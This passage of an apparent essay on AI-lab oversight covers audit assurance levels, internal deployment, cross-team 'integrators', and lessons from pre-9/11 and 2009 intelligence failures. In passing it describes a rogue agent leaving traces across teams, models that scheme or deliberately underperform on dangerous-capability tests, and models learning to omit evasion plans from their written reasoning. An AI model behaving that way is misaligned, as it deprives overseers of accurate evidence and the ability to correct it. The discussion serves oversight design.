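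Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, key staff | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
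| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some internals of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems in anything they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The internals of all models, continuous monitoring, any process or decision | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or several parties working together | Several million dollars a year |
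| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The rogue agent described earlier left traces in the records of four different teams. An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly miss it, because auditors at that level study one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. An AAL-2 auditor might find it if the sample happened to include the right logs. Only AAL-3 auditors could count on having access to all four sets of records while the agent was still active.

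In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and thought it might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. So the audits that labs can realistically commission today fall well short of letting reviewers see the whole system.

Even at the higher levels, the proposal doesn't give every auditor access to everything. The safeguards it mentions include having different auditors examine different parts of a company and showing the most sensitive material only to some of the team, on the lab's premises. The lead auditor takes responsibility for the combined conclusion. This is closer to keeping the compartments and appointing someone to combine the findings than to removing the compartments.

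The case rests mainly on reasoning and comparisons with other industries, and some of those comparisons are discouraging. Financial auditors see highly confidential records, yet they failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues blame auditors' dependence on a few large clients, which more access would not have fixed. Several of the paper's contributors work at Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, organizations that assess AI models and would presumably get some of the auditing work. That is a reason to want evidence from actual audits, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

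### Models that only the lab uses

Outside auditors may not even know that a lab's most capable model exists. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the company that developed it. They suspect internally deployed systems may get less testing and weaker safeguards than public ones, while having access to the company's code and computing power. They acknowledge that little public information exists about what labs do.

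Stix and colleagues compare three groups within a company that could be allowed to use a model. If the whole company can use it, many people with different expertise will see how it behaves. If only selected teams can, the risk of misuse falls, but the company may lose oversight of what the model can do and what people use it for. If only a few leaders can, there may be hardly any meaningful oversight.

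The same report recommends need-to-know limits on who may *use* a model, with tighter limits as models become more capable, but it treats information about the model separately. An internal team would test each model and report to an independent board, which would decide whether the company may use the model. The board could review usage patterns, audit permissions, and ask for outside assessments. Employees with access would get a description of the model's capabilities, since they might see only some of these in their own work. A lab could therefore let more people check a model while letting fewer people run it.

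The main concern in the report is "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills to avoid tighter restrictions. This undermines the calculation with the five reviewers, because a single deceptive model could suppress several signs at once. Letting reviewers see the whole system might partly protect against this. A reviewer who sees both test results and everyday work could notice that a model which fails hacking tests is suspiciously good at fixing security flaws, a comparison that a tester who sees only the scores can't make.

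### Overload, false alarms and familiar facts

The obvious objection is that people who can see everything won be able to take it all in. Vaughan made a related point about NASA, where so much paper circulated that busy managers relied on summaries. Tausczik and Huang gave online groups of 4 to 32 people a hidden-profile problem and found that people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups tended to share more facts, but evidently this didn't outweigh the drawbacks of size.

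More information can also make false alarms much more common if the threshold for flagging a project stays the same. In the calculation above, requiring four signs out of five flags about 7 safe projects per 1,000. Suppose the reviewers now look for 50 independent signs, each as common as before, but keep the threshold at four. The average safe project has ten, so the rule flags more than 99% of safe projects.

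This is an argument against a badly chosen threshold. If the lab instead required 20 of the 50 signs, it would catch nearly every dangerous project and flag only about one safe project per 1,000. Real signs would overlap far too much for results that good, but the example shows that more evidence doesn't have to mean more false alarms. Reviewers should decide beforehand how much evidence should trigger an investigation, so that they can't pick out a frightening combination afterwards.

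Investigations also take time. If each takes two working days, investigating only projects that show at least three of the five signs wastes about 116 days per 1,000 safe projects. Investigating every project that shows even one sign wastes more than 1,300 days, or over five years of one person's time. A lab that does this will either run out of investigators or teach them to stop taking alarms seriously.

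The hidden-profile experiments raise a different difficulty. Wide visibility should help groups that discuss only what everybody knows, but only if reviewers read the records they are allowed to see. If the security engineers keep reading security logs and the virologists keep reading biology results, the facts stay as divided as before, and the meeting goes just as badly. Adding more people to the meeting isn't a reliable fix, since larger groups tend to spend a greater share of their time on information they already share.

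The way a lab runs its meetings may matter as much as who has access. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that just one member had. So before anyone proposes an explanation, it would make sense for each reviewer to write down what only they have seen.

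Another option is to assign someone to argue against the emerging consensus. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better choices than groups that talked freely, though they also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the best answer is harder to find.

Neither technique requires every reviewer to have access to every record. Wide access also creates a security risk, because each additional person who can read the records could leak them. If most of those readers never look beyond their own specialty, the lab takes on that risk for very little benefit.

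## The case for a small group with access to everything

A lab could avoid much of that risk by keeping its compartments and letting only a few people cross them. The Manhattan Project eventually did something similar at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers who did not know what they were making had begun handling uranium in ways that could have killed them.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that Oak Ridge was separating out uranium-235, the explosive kind, and kept getting its purity measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, wanted to go and see why. The Army objected because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally got in, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and were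 surprised when he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

Army officials knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. Dissolved in water, a small fraction of that amount could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the entire plant at Oak Ridge and note where material would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos worked out the safe amounts, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. There he found that Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so a person responsible for only one room could not have judged whether it was safe.

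The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to hand over safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant unless the staff there knew how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

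Feynman, who liked telling stories, told this one long after the war. The Nuclear Museum and the National Park Service confirm that he worked on safety at Oak Ridge, but the conversations and most of the details come only from him. If his account is right, the discovery was partly luck, since Segrè had gone there about a measurement problem. Nobody at the plant knew enough to recognize the danger, so nobody there could have reported it. The remedy was both to send in people who could see everything and to tell the staff more.

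### What the group would need

An integrator at an AI lab would need most of what Segrè and Feynman eventually got, and would need it before anything went wrong.

Access should not depend on the team under review. If integrators have to ask the training team for its logs, the team will probably send only the entries it considers relevant. If it didn't report an unusual entry because the entry looked harmless, it will leave that entry out for the same reason. A request also reveals what the integrators suspect, which is awkward if they suspect an employee.

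A handful of people can't read everything, so other staff need a duty to report to them. That duty has to cover minor signs that have an innocent explanation, because a distributed anomaly is made up of such signs. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Staff must also feel safe using such a process. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, told the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

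The integrators also need time. If they all run other departments, they will read only what is on the agenda for the next release meeting, and nobody will compare the logs. The joint CIA and FBI team that caught the spy Aldrich Ames spent years on the case. A lab rarely has years, but its integrators will probably need more than an hour before a meeting.

An integrator who lacks the authority to stop work has to persuade the manager whose project is at stake, with evidence that is almost always ambiguous, while the agent keeps running. A short pause is much easier to justify than a cancellation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for such pauses. When monitoring software detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. They are expected to pause the activity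 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the rule covers what the software flags, so a person who has pieced together a suspicion from several unremarkable records may not be able to invoke it.

Finally, the group needs a route to the board when management is the obstacle. Executives may have good reasons to overrule a pause, but if integrators report only to them, the board may never learn there was a warning, just as NASA's top officials never heard about the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

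### What four readers cost, and what 200 cost

Suppose a lab gives four integrators access to secrets whose leak would cost it $500 million. At the earlier rate of 0.5% per reader, the yearly chance of a leak is about 2%, so the expected cost is about $10 million a year.

Suppose also that the lab has a 5% chance each year of an AI incident that would do $1 billion of damage, the amount OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses in defining systemic risk. If nobody catches the problem in time, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Without integrators the lab catches 20% of such problems in time, and with them it catches 60%. Integrators therefore prevent an additional 40% of the expected loss, or $20 million a year, which is twice the expected cost of leaks.

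Now suppose the lab opens the same records to 200 people instead, and timely detection rises to 70%.

| | Four integrators | 200 readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of a leak | 2% | 63% |
| Expected cost of leaks | $10 million | $315 million |
| Timely detection (20% without them) | 60% | 70% |
| Expected saving from detection | $20 million | $25 million |
| Net result per year | $10 million gain | $290 million loss |

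The comparison depends on how much a leak is expected to cost. At $500 million per leak, the 200 readers would have expected losses of $315 million, far more than the $40 million they would save even if they caught every problem. At $5 million per leak, their net gain would be about $22 million, compared with $20 million for the four integrators. The two arrangements have equal net gains when a leak costs about $8 million.

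It is less clear whether the four integrators are worth having at all. They would cost more than they save if they raised detection only to 40%, if incidents were half as likely as assumed, or if each integrator's chance of leaking were above about 1% a year. If spies focused on the four and raised each one's risk to 5%, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of leaks would be $93 million a year.

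The case for wide visibility is stronger when the possible disaster is much larger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a $300 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the 10-percentage-point increase in detection from having 200 readers is worth $300 million a year, almost exactly the extra cost of their leaks. So people who take catastrophic risk seriously can reasonably favor wide visibility, unless they think the leak itself could help cause a catastrophe, as stolen weights or training methods might.

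All these inputs are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often real integrators catch problems in time. The example also assumes that the secret is new to everyone who gets access. If 200 engineers already know it, adding four integrators adds less than $4 million a year in expected losses from leaks.

### Sorting records by harm and usefulness

A lab should handle each record according to how much harm it would do if it leaked and how useful it is for detecting danger. Records that are useful and fairly harmless can go to many reviewers, while useful but damaging ones go only to the integrators. Damaging records that are not much use to reviewers should stay locked up. The ratings below are rough judgments.

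| Record | Harm if leaked | Value for detection | Who should see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Very high | Low, since reviewers can test a model without a copy | No reviewer needs a copy |
| Training methods | High and hard to reverse | Moderate, and occasionally decisive | Integrators, who can answer other reviewers' questions |
| Alerts | Usually low without user data or system details | High, but only for a short time | All safety and security reviewers |
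| Incident notes | High until someone fixes the security hole | High | Integrators immediately, other reviewers after the fix |
| Test anomalies | Usually low, but high if they include weapons instructions | High | All reviewers, without the dangerous content |

Access to training methods is the hardest to assign. Suppose a model's written reasoning stops mentioning ways around its restrictions. An alignment tester might take this as good news, but someone who knew that a new training method penalized such remarks would wonder whether the model had only learned not to write them down. The tester needs to know only about the penalty, and an integrator who knows the full training recipe can tell them.

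A weakness of the rule is that a record's potential for harm and its usefulness both depend on what it is combined with. A network alert may look worthless until someone compares it with a login record, and a spy can piece together a secret from small bits of information. Sorting whole categories of records is therefore safer than judging each record separately. Integrators should also be able to challenge a team that labels its own records too sensitive to share.

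### How the group can fail

Feynman also had a story about the danger of gathering every secret in one place. After the war he went back to Los Alamos and needed some documents on a Saturday. The library kept them in a vault with armed guards. But the man who decided which documents to declassify was tired of walking to the library, so he kept copies of them all in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman guessed the combination, 27-18-28, from the mathematical constant *e*, and it opened all nine.

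The man had a good reason to read everything, but what he did for convenience made the guards at the vault nearly pointless. A lab can reduce this risk by having integrators read records where they are stored, without making copies, and by logging their searches. It could also require two people to open the most sensitive files.

Overload is a more ordinary problem. Four integrators have about 880 working days a year between them. In the earlier example with five reviewers, requiring three signs out of five before investigating flagged 58 safe projects per 1,000, and each investigation took two days. At that rate, they could cover about 7,600 projects a year. If any single sign triggered an investigation, they could cover only about 650.

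A large lab's agents probably run far more sessions than that, so software has to do the first round of sorting. In the monitoring system OpenAI described in August, detectors that use little computing power constantly monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning, which may not be enough to connect a strange command with, say, the login of an employee who is on holiday.

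Other reviewers may also stop looking because they assume the integrators will catch whatever they miss. In the cost example, suppose ordinary reviewers catch 20% of problems and the integrators independently catch half, so together they catch 60%. If the ordinary reviewers stopped looking entirely, detection would fall to 50% and the saving to $15 million. That is still more than the leaks cost, but the true drop would be larger because integrators rely on other people's reports.

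Telling staff why their work matters might help. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young technicians who ran calculations on punched cards without knowing what the numbers meant. Once security officials let him explain the work, the group went from solving three problems in nine months to solving nine in three months, and invented its own methods for correcting errors. He had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

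### OpenAI's safety committees

Management can also capture such a group by choosing its members and controlling its resources. This is a concern with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is otherwise much like a team of integrators. It approves the company's descriptions of how severe harm could happen, can request deeper tests or outside opinions, and has a fast track for urgent risks.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, however, the group only advises and is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership also picks the group's chair, decides whether to reappoint members, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. A member who hopes to be reappointed has some reason not to press an unwelcome suspicion, although there is no public evidence that anyone has held back.

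The board's Safety and Security Committee is further from management. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on releasing new models, although under the Preparedness Framework leadership makes that decision and the board can reverse it. Either way, the power is useful only if directors hear about a problem in time.

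Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He is an alignment researcher who helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That suggests he will ask hard questions. But even an expert director can't spend days comparing server logs, and it isn't clear that anyone does this on the committee's behalf.

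Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's 2024 policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and the officer also handled staff reports of possible violations. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils of senior staff review the company's response when a model approaches a danger threshold. Like OpenAI's arrangement, both seem to depend mainly on reports written by other people.

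### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team might have been a good place for integrators. The argument over whether the company disbanded the team in the summer of 2026 is partly about what counts as disbanding. OpenAI told The Next Web that it still has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for this work.

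OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team and called the change "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The change came before an expected stock market listing, while chief executive Sam Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests". Jan Leike, who led an earlier OpenAI safety team until 2024, accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products".

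Critics could also point to the reorganization in July, when OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places this in a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. Safety staff may find it harder to insist on a delay when they work under the same executive as the people building the model.

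The case for splitting up the work is reasonable. A central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers can get problems fixed. OpenAI also showed in August that it could still slow down, when it paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, so these steps are weak evidence for the new structure.

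The old structure had not prevented the Hugging Face incident either. Nothing public suggests that the Preparedness team routinely compared network logs, employee accounts and test results, so OpenAI may have lost only the potential for a group of integrators. Jain could now fill that role if she or her staff have the time and can read the security team's records without asking.

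## Warnings missed before September 11, 2001 and on Christmas Day 2009

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In the popular account, the government missed the plot because several agencies each held part of the evidence and secrecy rules kept them from comparing it. The government had relaxed many of those rules by Christmas Day 2009, when a passenger boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The agencies had again held the evidence beforehand. Comparing the two cases gives a rough test of the popular account, because if secrecy rules were the main cause of the failure in 2001, the agencies should have done much better in 2009.

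### The Phoenix memo

On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, was sending students to American aviation colleges. Williams had noticed that many people under investigation in Arizona were training as pilots or aircraft engineers. He asked headquarters to have field offices contact these colleges, to discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies, and to consider getting visa information on people coming to study at them.

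The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) traces the memo's path. An assistant at headquarters assigned it to an analyst in the Radical Fundamentalist Unit, who thought it belonged to the Bin Laden unit. On August 7, an analyst in that unit agreed to take it. The first analyst then closed the assignment in the computer system, partly because her chief wanted assignments closed promptly. The second analyst put a yellow note with a to-do list on her copy of the memo, but more urgent threats kept her from getting back to it before September 11.

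Williams had addressed the memo to two unit chiefs, among others, but neither chief read it before the attacks. The FBI's computer system alerted only the person assigned to a document, so everyone else had to search for their own names. In New York, an agent on the squad that investigated bin Laden did read it, and considered the main suspect's connection to bin Laden "tenuous, at best". He and several others pointed out that Middle Eastern students commonly trained at American flight schools.

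No secrecy rule stopped the memo inside the FBI. It stalled mainly because nobody had the job of looking for patterns across bin Laden cases. The bureau had analysts who did this kind of work, but the only one assigned to bin Laden had transferred in early July, and nobody had replaced her. The New York agent arguably misread the memo, but that is a harsh judgment given that Williams was thinking of bombs and sabotage, not suicide pilots. He was offering a theory, marked it "routine", and expected to wait at least a couple of months for an answer.

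In *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission doubts that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thinks it might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

That lead came from Minnesota five weeks later. Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying, was paying to learn how to take off and land a Boeing 747. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 he had in the bank. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation on August 15, and immigration officers soon arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected he was planning a hijacking.

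The agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop but doubted they had enough evidence for an ordinary criminal warrant. Another option was a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), for which agents must show that the suspect is probably working for a "foreign power", a term that can include a terrorist group. French officials connected Moussaoui to a rebel leader in Chechnya. FBI headquarters decided this link wasn't enough, and its lawyers declined to apply for the warrant. When a Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters he was trying to keep someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, the agent there replied that this was not going to happen.

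News of the arrest spread fairly widely. On August 24 the CIA described Moussaoui to its contacts in London and Paris as a possible "suicide hijacker". The CIA's director, George Tenet, had heard about him the day before, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but considered it an FBI case and didn't raise it with the White House or the FBI. On September 4 the FBI sent six agencies a summary that left out the case agent's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane. Headquarters also told the Minneapolis office not to give its fuller report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Minneapolis supervisor got around this by sending the agent to the local FAA office, but the FAA seems to have done nothing.

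The order about the FAA report is the only clear case in which someone was forbidden to share information. People mostly had the facts and disagreed about them. Headquarters may have been right about the law, since the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that it was not clear whether the agents had probable cause.

Better evidence existed, but nobody collected it in time. Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist caught at the Canadian border in December 1999, was by then cooperating with investigators and could have identified Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. On September 13, British intelligence found evidence of Moussaoui's training. According to the 9/11 Commission, either piece of information would have ended the deadlock.

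The Phoenix memo could have helped too. The Radical Fundamentalist Unit closed its assignment on the memo on August 7 and was handling the Moussaoui case at headquarters before the end of the month. Williams had listed the unit's chief among the memo's recipients, but the chief hadn't seen it.

### The two men from Kuala Lumpur

The CIA had a much more direct lead in January 2000, twenty months before the attacks. It was watching a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. Two of the men there, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. CIA officers knew Mihdhar had an American visa. They lost track of both men in Bangkok, and on January 15 the two landed in Los Angeles.

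The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) describes how the case lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it. On January 14 the head of the CIA's Bin Laden unit was still telling his superiors that officials were tracking the men, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was. In March, officials in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The officer who had handled the case had by then moved to other work. Several people in the unit opened the message, but none acted on it.

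In May 2001, as reports of an impending attack multiplied, a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", went back to the old messages. He found the ones about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but he was focused on Southeast Asia and didn't suggest to his FBI counterpart that the men might be in the United States. That summer he asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to go through everything again in her free time. She started on July 24 and found the message about the visa that day, then the one about Los Angeles on August 21. The next day immigration officials told her and a colleague that Mihdhar had left the country and returned on July 4. By August 24 both men were on the State Department's watchlist.

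"John" and the analyst came closest to being integrators. Each came from one agency and worked inside the other. In four weeks, using one person's spare time, they did what the CIA had failed to do in eighteen months. Neither was formally assigned the work or had any authority over the search that followed. "John" had also looked at the key facts in May and missed their significance, so access across agencies was not enough by itself.

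### How "the wall" worked, and how people misapplied it

The rule blamed most is "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations. FISA warrants were for gathering foreign intelligence, and courts let prosecutors use what agents found only if that was the primary purpose. If prosecutors seemed to be directing a wiretap, a judge might throw out the evidence or refuse the next warrant. In 1995 the Justice Department wrote procedures to keep the two sides apart. The separation later spread within the FBI, so agents on intelligence cases could not freely brief colleagues on criminal ones. Information could still be shared, but only through set procedures.

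On June 11, 2001, an analyst from FBI headquarters met agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen eight months earlier. She showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked who had been following the people in them and why. The analyst had read reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she didn't mention them. The agents would have recognized the facility from one of their earlier cases.

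A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He didn't volunteer this, and later told investigators that he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new American visa.

In late August, when the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar, one of the Cole agents wanted to help. The headquarters analyst told him that the wall barred him from taking part because he was a criminal investigator. She also thought he had to destroy his copy of the request. At his insistence, she consulted the FBI's national security lawyers. When she reported that they agreed with her, he wrote back that "someday someone will die".

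She had misunderstood the rules, according to the 9/11 Commission. The FBI wanted Mihdhar in connection with the Cole bombing, so the agent could have searched for him under the open criminal case, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with the agent. Instead, the search went to just one other agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The analyst had marked the request "routine", which gave him 30 days, and he was still working on it on September 11.

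The wall did stop people from sharing information, but in August this happened because they thought it was stricter than it was. One remedy is to abolish such a rule. Another is to give staff quick, correct answers about what it allows, though the analyst did consult the lawyers and still got it wrong. It's hard to know how much the Cole agents would have achieved. The Commission thinks a better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that the FBI would have needed luck as well as skill.

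### Fifty or sixty readers

Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people inside the CIA read at least one of six messages about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). They included managers and junior staff, analysts and field officers, and people on loan from the FBI and the NSA. No rule prevented the CIA from sending the two names to the watchlist, and its Counterterrorist Center had reminded all field offices in December 1999 that they were obliged to submit such names.

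If each of 55 readers had an independent 5% chance of getting the names onto the list, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.95^55, or about 6%. Either each reader's chance of acting was much lower than 5%, or their failures were connected. A connection seems more plausible, since someone who sees that dozens of colleagues received the same message may well assume that one of them is dealing with it.

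Some readers had a specific reason to assume that the FBI had been told. On January 5, 2000, an FBI agent working at the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI about the men's travel. The same day, a CIA officer told several offices that the information had already gone to the FBI. The draft never went out, and nobody seems to have checked whether the FBI had the information. The inspector general's team could not confirm that the FBI had received it any other way.

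Accounts differ on why the draft stalled. The CIA's inspector general thought it stalled apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. CBS News reported that, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, the agent never got the required approval from the deputy chief of the CIA's Bin Laden unit. The approval requirement may therefore have contributed to the most important lapse.

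The 2002 Joint Inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees blamed the CIA's poor information sharing partly on its wish to protect sources and methods. The CIA Office of Inspector General agreed with much of this account but thought reluctance to share was not the basic problem. It put more weight on excessive workloads, unclear duties and bad management. For example, CIA managers often expected officers on loan from other agencies to keep those agencies informed, but most of the officers thought their job was to work for the CIA, and nobody had put their responsibilities in writing.

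The inspector general who reached this conclusion worked for the CIA, but he was hardly protecting his colleagues, since he also recommended that a board review the performance of named senior officials, including the agency's former director. Some of those officials objected in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, writing that they had found serious problems with almost every charge they were able to research and that the inspector general had used the agency's messages selectively. The figure of 50 to 60 also doesn't measure how many people read the messages closely.

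### What stopped each warning

On July 5, 2001, White House officials arranged for the CIA to brief domestic agencies on the threat. Attendees recalled being told not to share what they heard, though a White House official remembered a looser instruction to "do what you can" within the classification rules. An immigration official asked for a summary she could send to field offices but never got one.

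In January 2001, a joint CIA-FBI source recognized a planner of the Cole bombing in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. The FBI agent working with the source didn't speak the source's language, and the identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the agent had no access to. The CIA officer, who was the agent's friend, may not have realized that the identification mattered.

The CIA also had reports about a plotter known as "Mukhtar", and separate reports that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On August 28 it learned that Mukhtar was Mohammed's nickname. The unit responsible for Mohammed was trying to arrest him and did no analysis, so nobody connected the reports.

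| Lapse | Why the information went no further | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two men lost in Bangkok, January 2000 | No one kept tracking them | Nobody monitoring |
| Draft message about Mihdhar's visa | Inquiries give different reasons | Disputed: forbidden, or nobody assigned |
| News of Hazmi's flight, March 2000 | The responsible officer had moved on | Nobody assigned |
| Cole planner identified, January 2001 | FBI agent could not read the CIA's internal reports | Partly forbidden |
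| New York meeting, June 2001 | Two analysts thought they could not say what they knew | Forbidden |
| Briefing for domestic agencies, July 2001 | Officials told those attending not to spread it | Forbidden |
| Phoenix memo at headquarters | No analyst had time for it | Nobody assigned |
| Phoenix memo in New York | The agent found the theory weak | Misread |
| Moussaoui warrant | Headquarters thought the evidence too thin | Misread, though perhaps right in law |
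| Moussaoui report for the FAA | Headquarters told agents to withhold it | Forbidden |
| Moussaoui's time in the camps | Nobody obtained the evidence in time | Nobody monitoring |
| Cole agents and the search for Mihdhar | Analyst misunderstood the wall | Forbidden, by mistake |
| "Mukhtar" reports | The responsible unit did no analysis | Nobody assigned |

Rules about sharing, or mistaken beliefs about them, clearly stopped four of these thirteen warnings and may have contributed to two more. That is more than any other single cause, so critics of secrecy have a point, but it is less than half, and the count depends on how one divides up the story. In early 2000 the CIA could have used the watchlist without breaking any rule and would have had more than a year to follow up, whereas the June meeting and the August search came much later, when there was less time to find anyone.

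By late August all three leads were in the same section of FBI headquarters. The acting chief of its Bin Laden unit had heard briefly about the Phoenix memo, and an analyst consulted him before sending out the request to find Mihdhar. But nobody in the section was assigned to compare its cases with each other or with the warnings that were alarming the White House. The 9/11 Commission considered labels such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" too narrow, and in *How to do it?*, the thirteenth chapter of its report, it concluded that "no one was firmly in charge". It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

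The agencies had shared a great deal during one short period before the attacks. In December 1999, Jordan arrested al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, Ressam was caught at the border with explosives, and people were already worried about computers failing at the turn of the millennium. The FBI, which normally told other agencies almost nothing, passed on information freely, and local police and airport managers saw reports they had never been shown before. The wall was in place then too, so the rules allowed much more sharing than was usual. The head of the CIA's Bin Laden unit later suggested that the effort had exhausted his staff and that they let up after the alert, which was when they lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi.

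### The Detroit flight

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it approached Detroit from Amsterdam. The explosive caught fire but failed to detonate, and passengers and crew overpowered him. He had received the bomb from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

Five weeks earlier, his father, a prominent banker, had warned the American embassy in Nigeria that his son had come under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. Intelligence agencies also knew that the Yemeni branch wanted to strike the United States, and they had fragments of information about a Nigerian working with it, including part of a name. Abdulmutallab still had a valid American visa.

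The White House review, published in summary in January 2010, found that analysts at the CIA and at the National Counterterrorism Center, set up after 2001 to combine intelligence from different agencies, could already see the information they needed. The wall that had restricted information sharing before September 11 had been removed years earlier, but the fragments were scattered through a huge volume of other reports, and no analyst put them together. Under the standards of the time, the father's warning alone was not enough to keep his son off a plane, and watchlist staff did not search every database for more information. A misspelling of the son's name initially led the State Department to think he had no visa.

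The Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 failures in its May 2010 report on the attempted bombing. They fall into roughly six kinds.

| Kind of failure | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa and watchlist | 4 | The State Department did not revoke the visa, and watchlist staff did no further research |
| Reports that failed to reach people | 3 | The CIA did not send out key reports until after the attack, and FBI analysts could not open everything relevant |
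| Incomplete searches | 2 | A CIA name search was too limited to find key reports |
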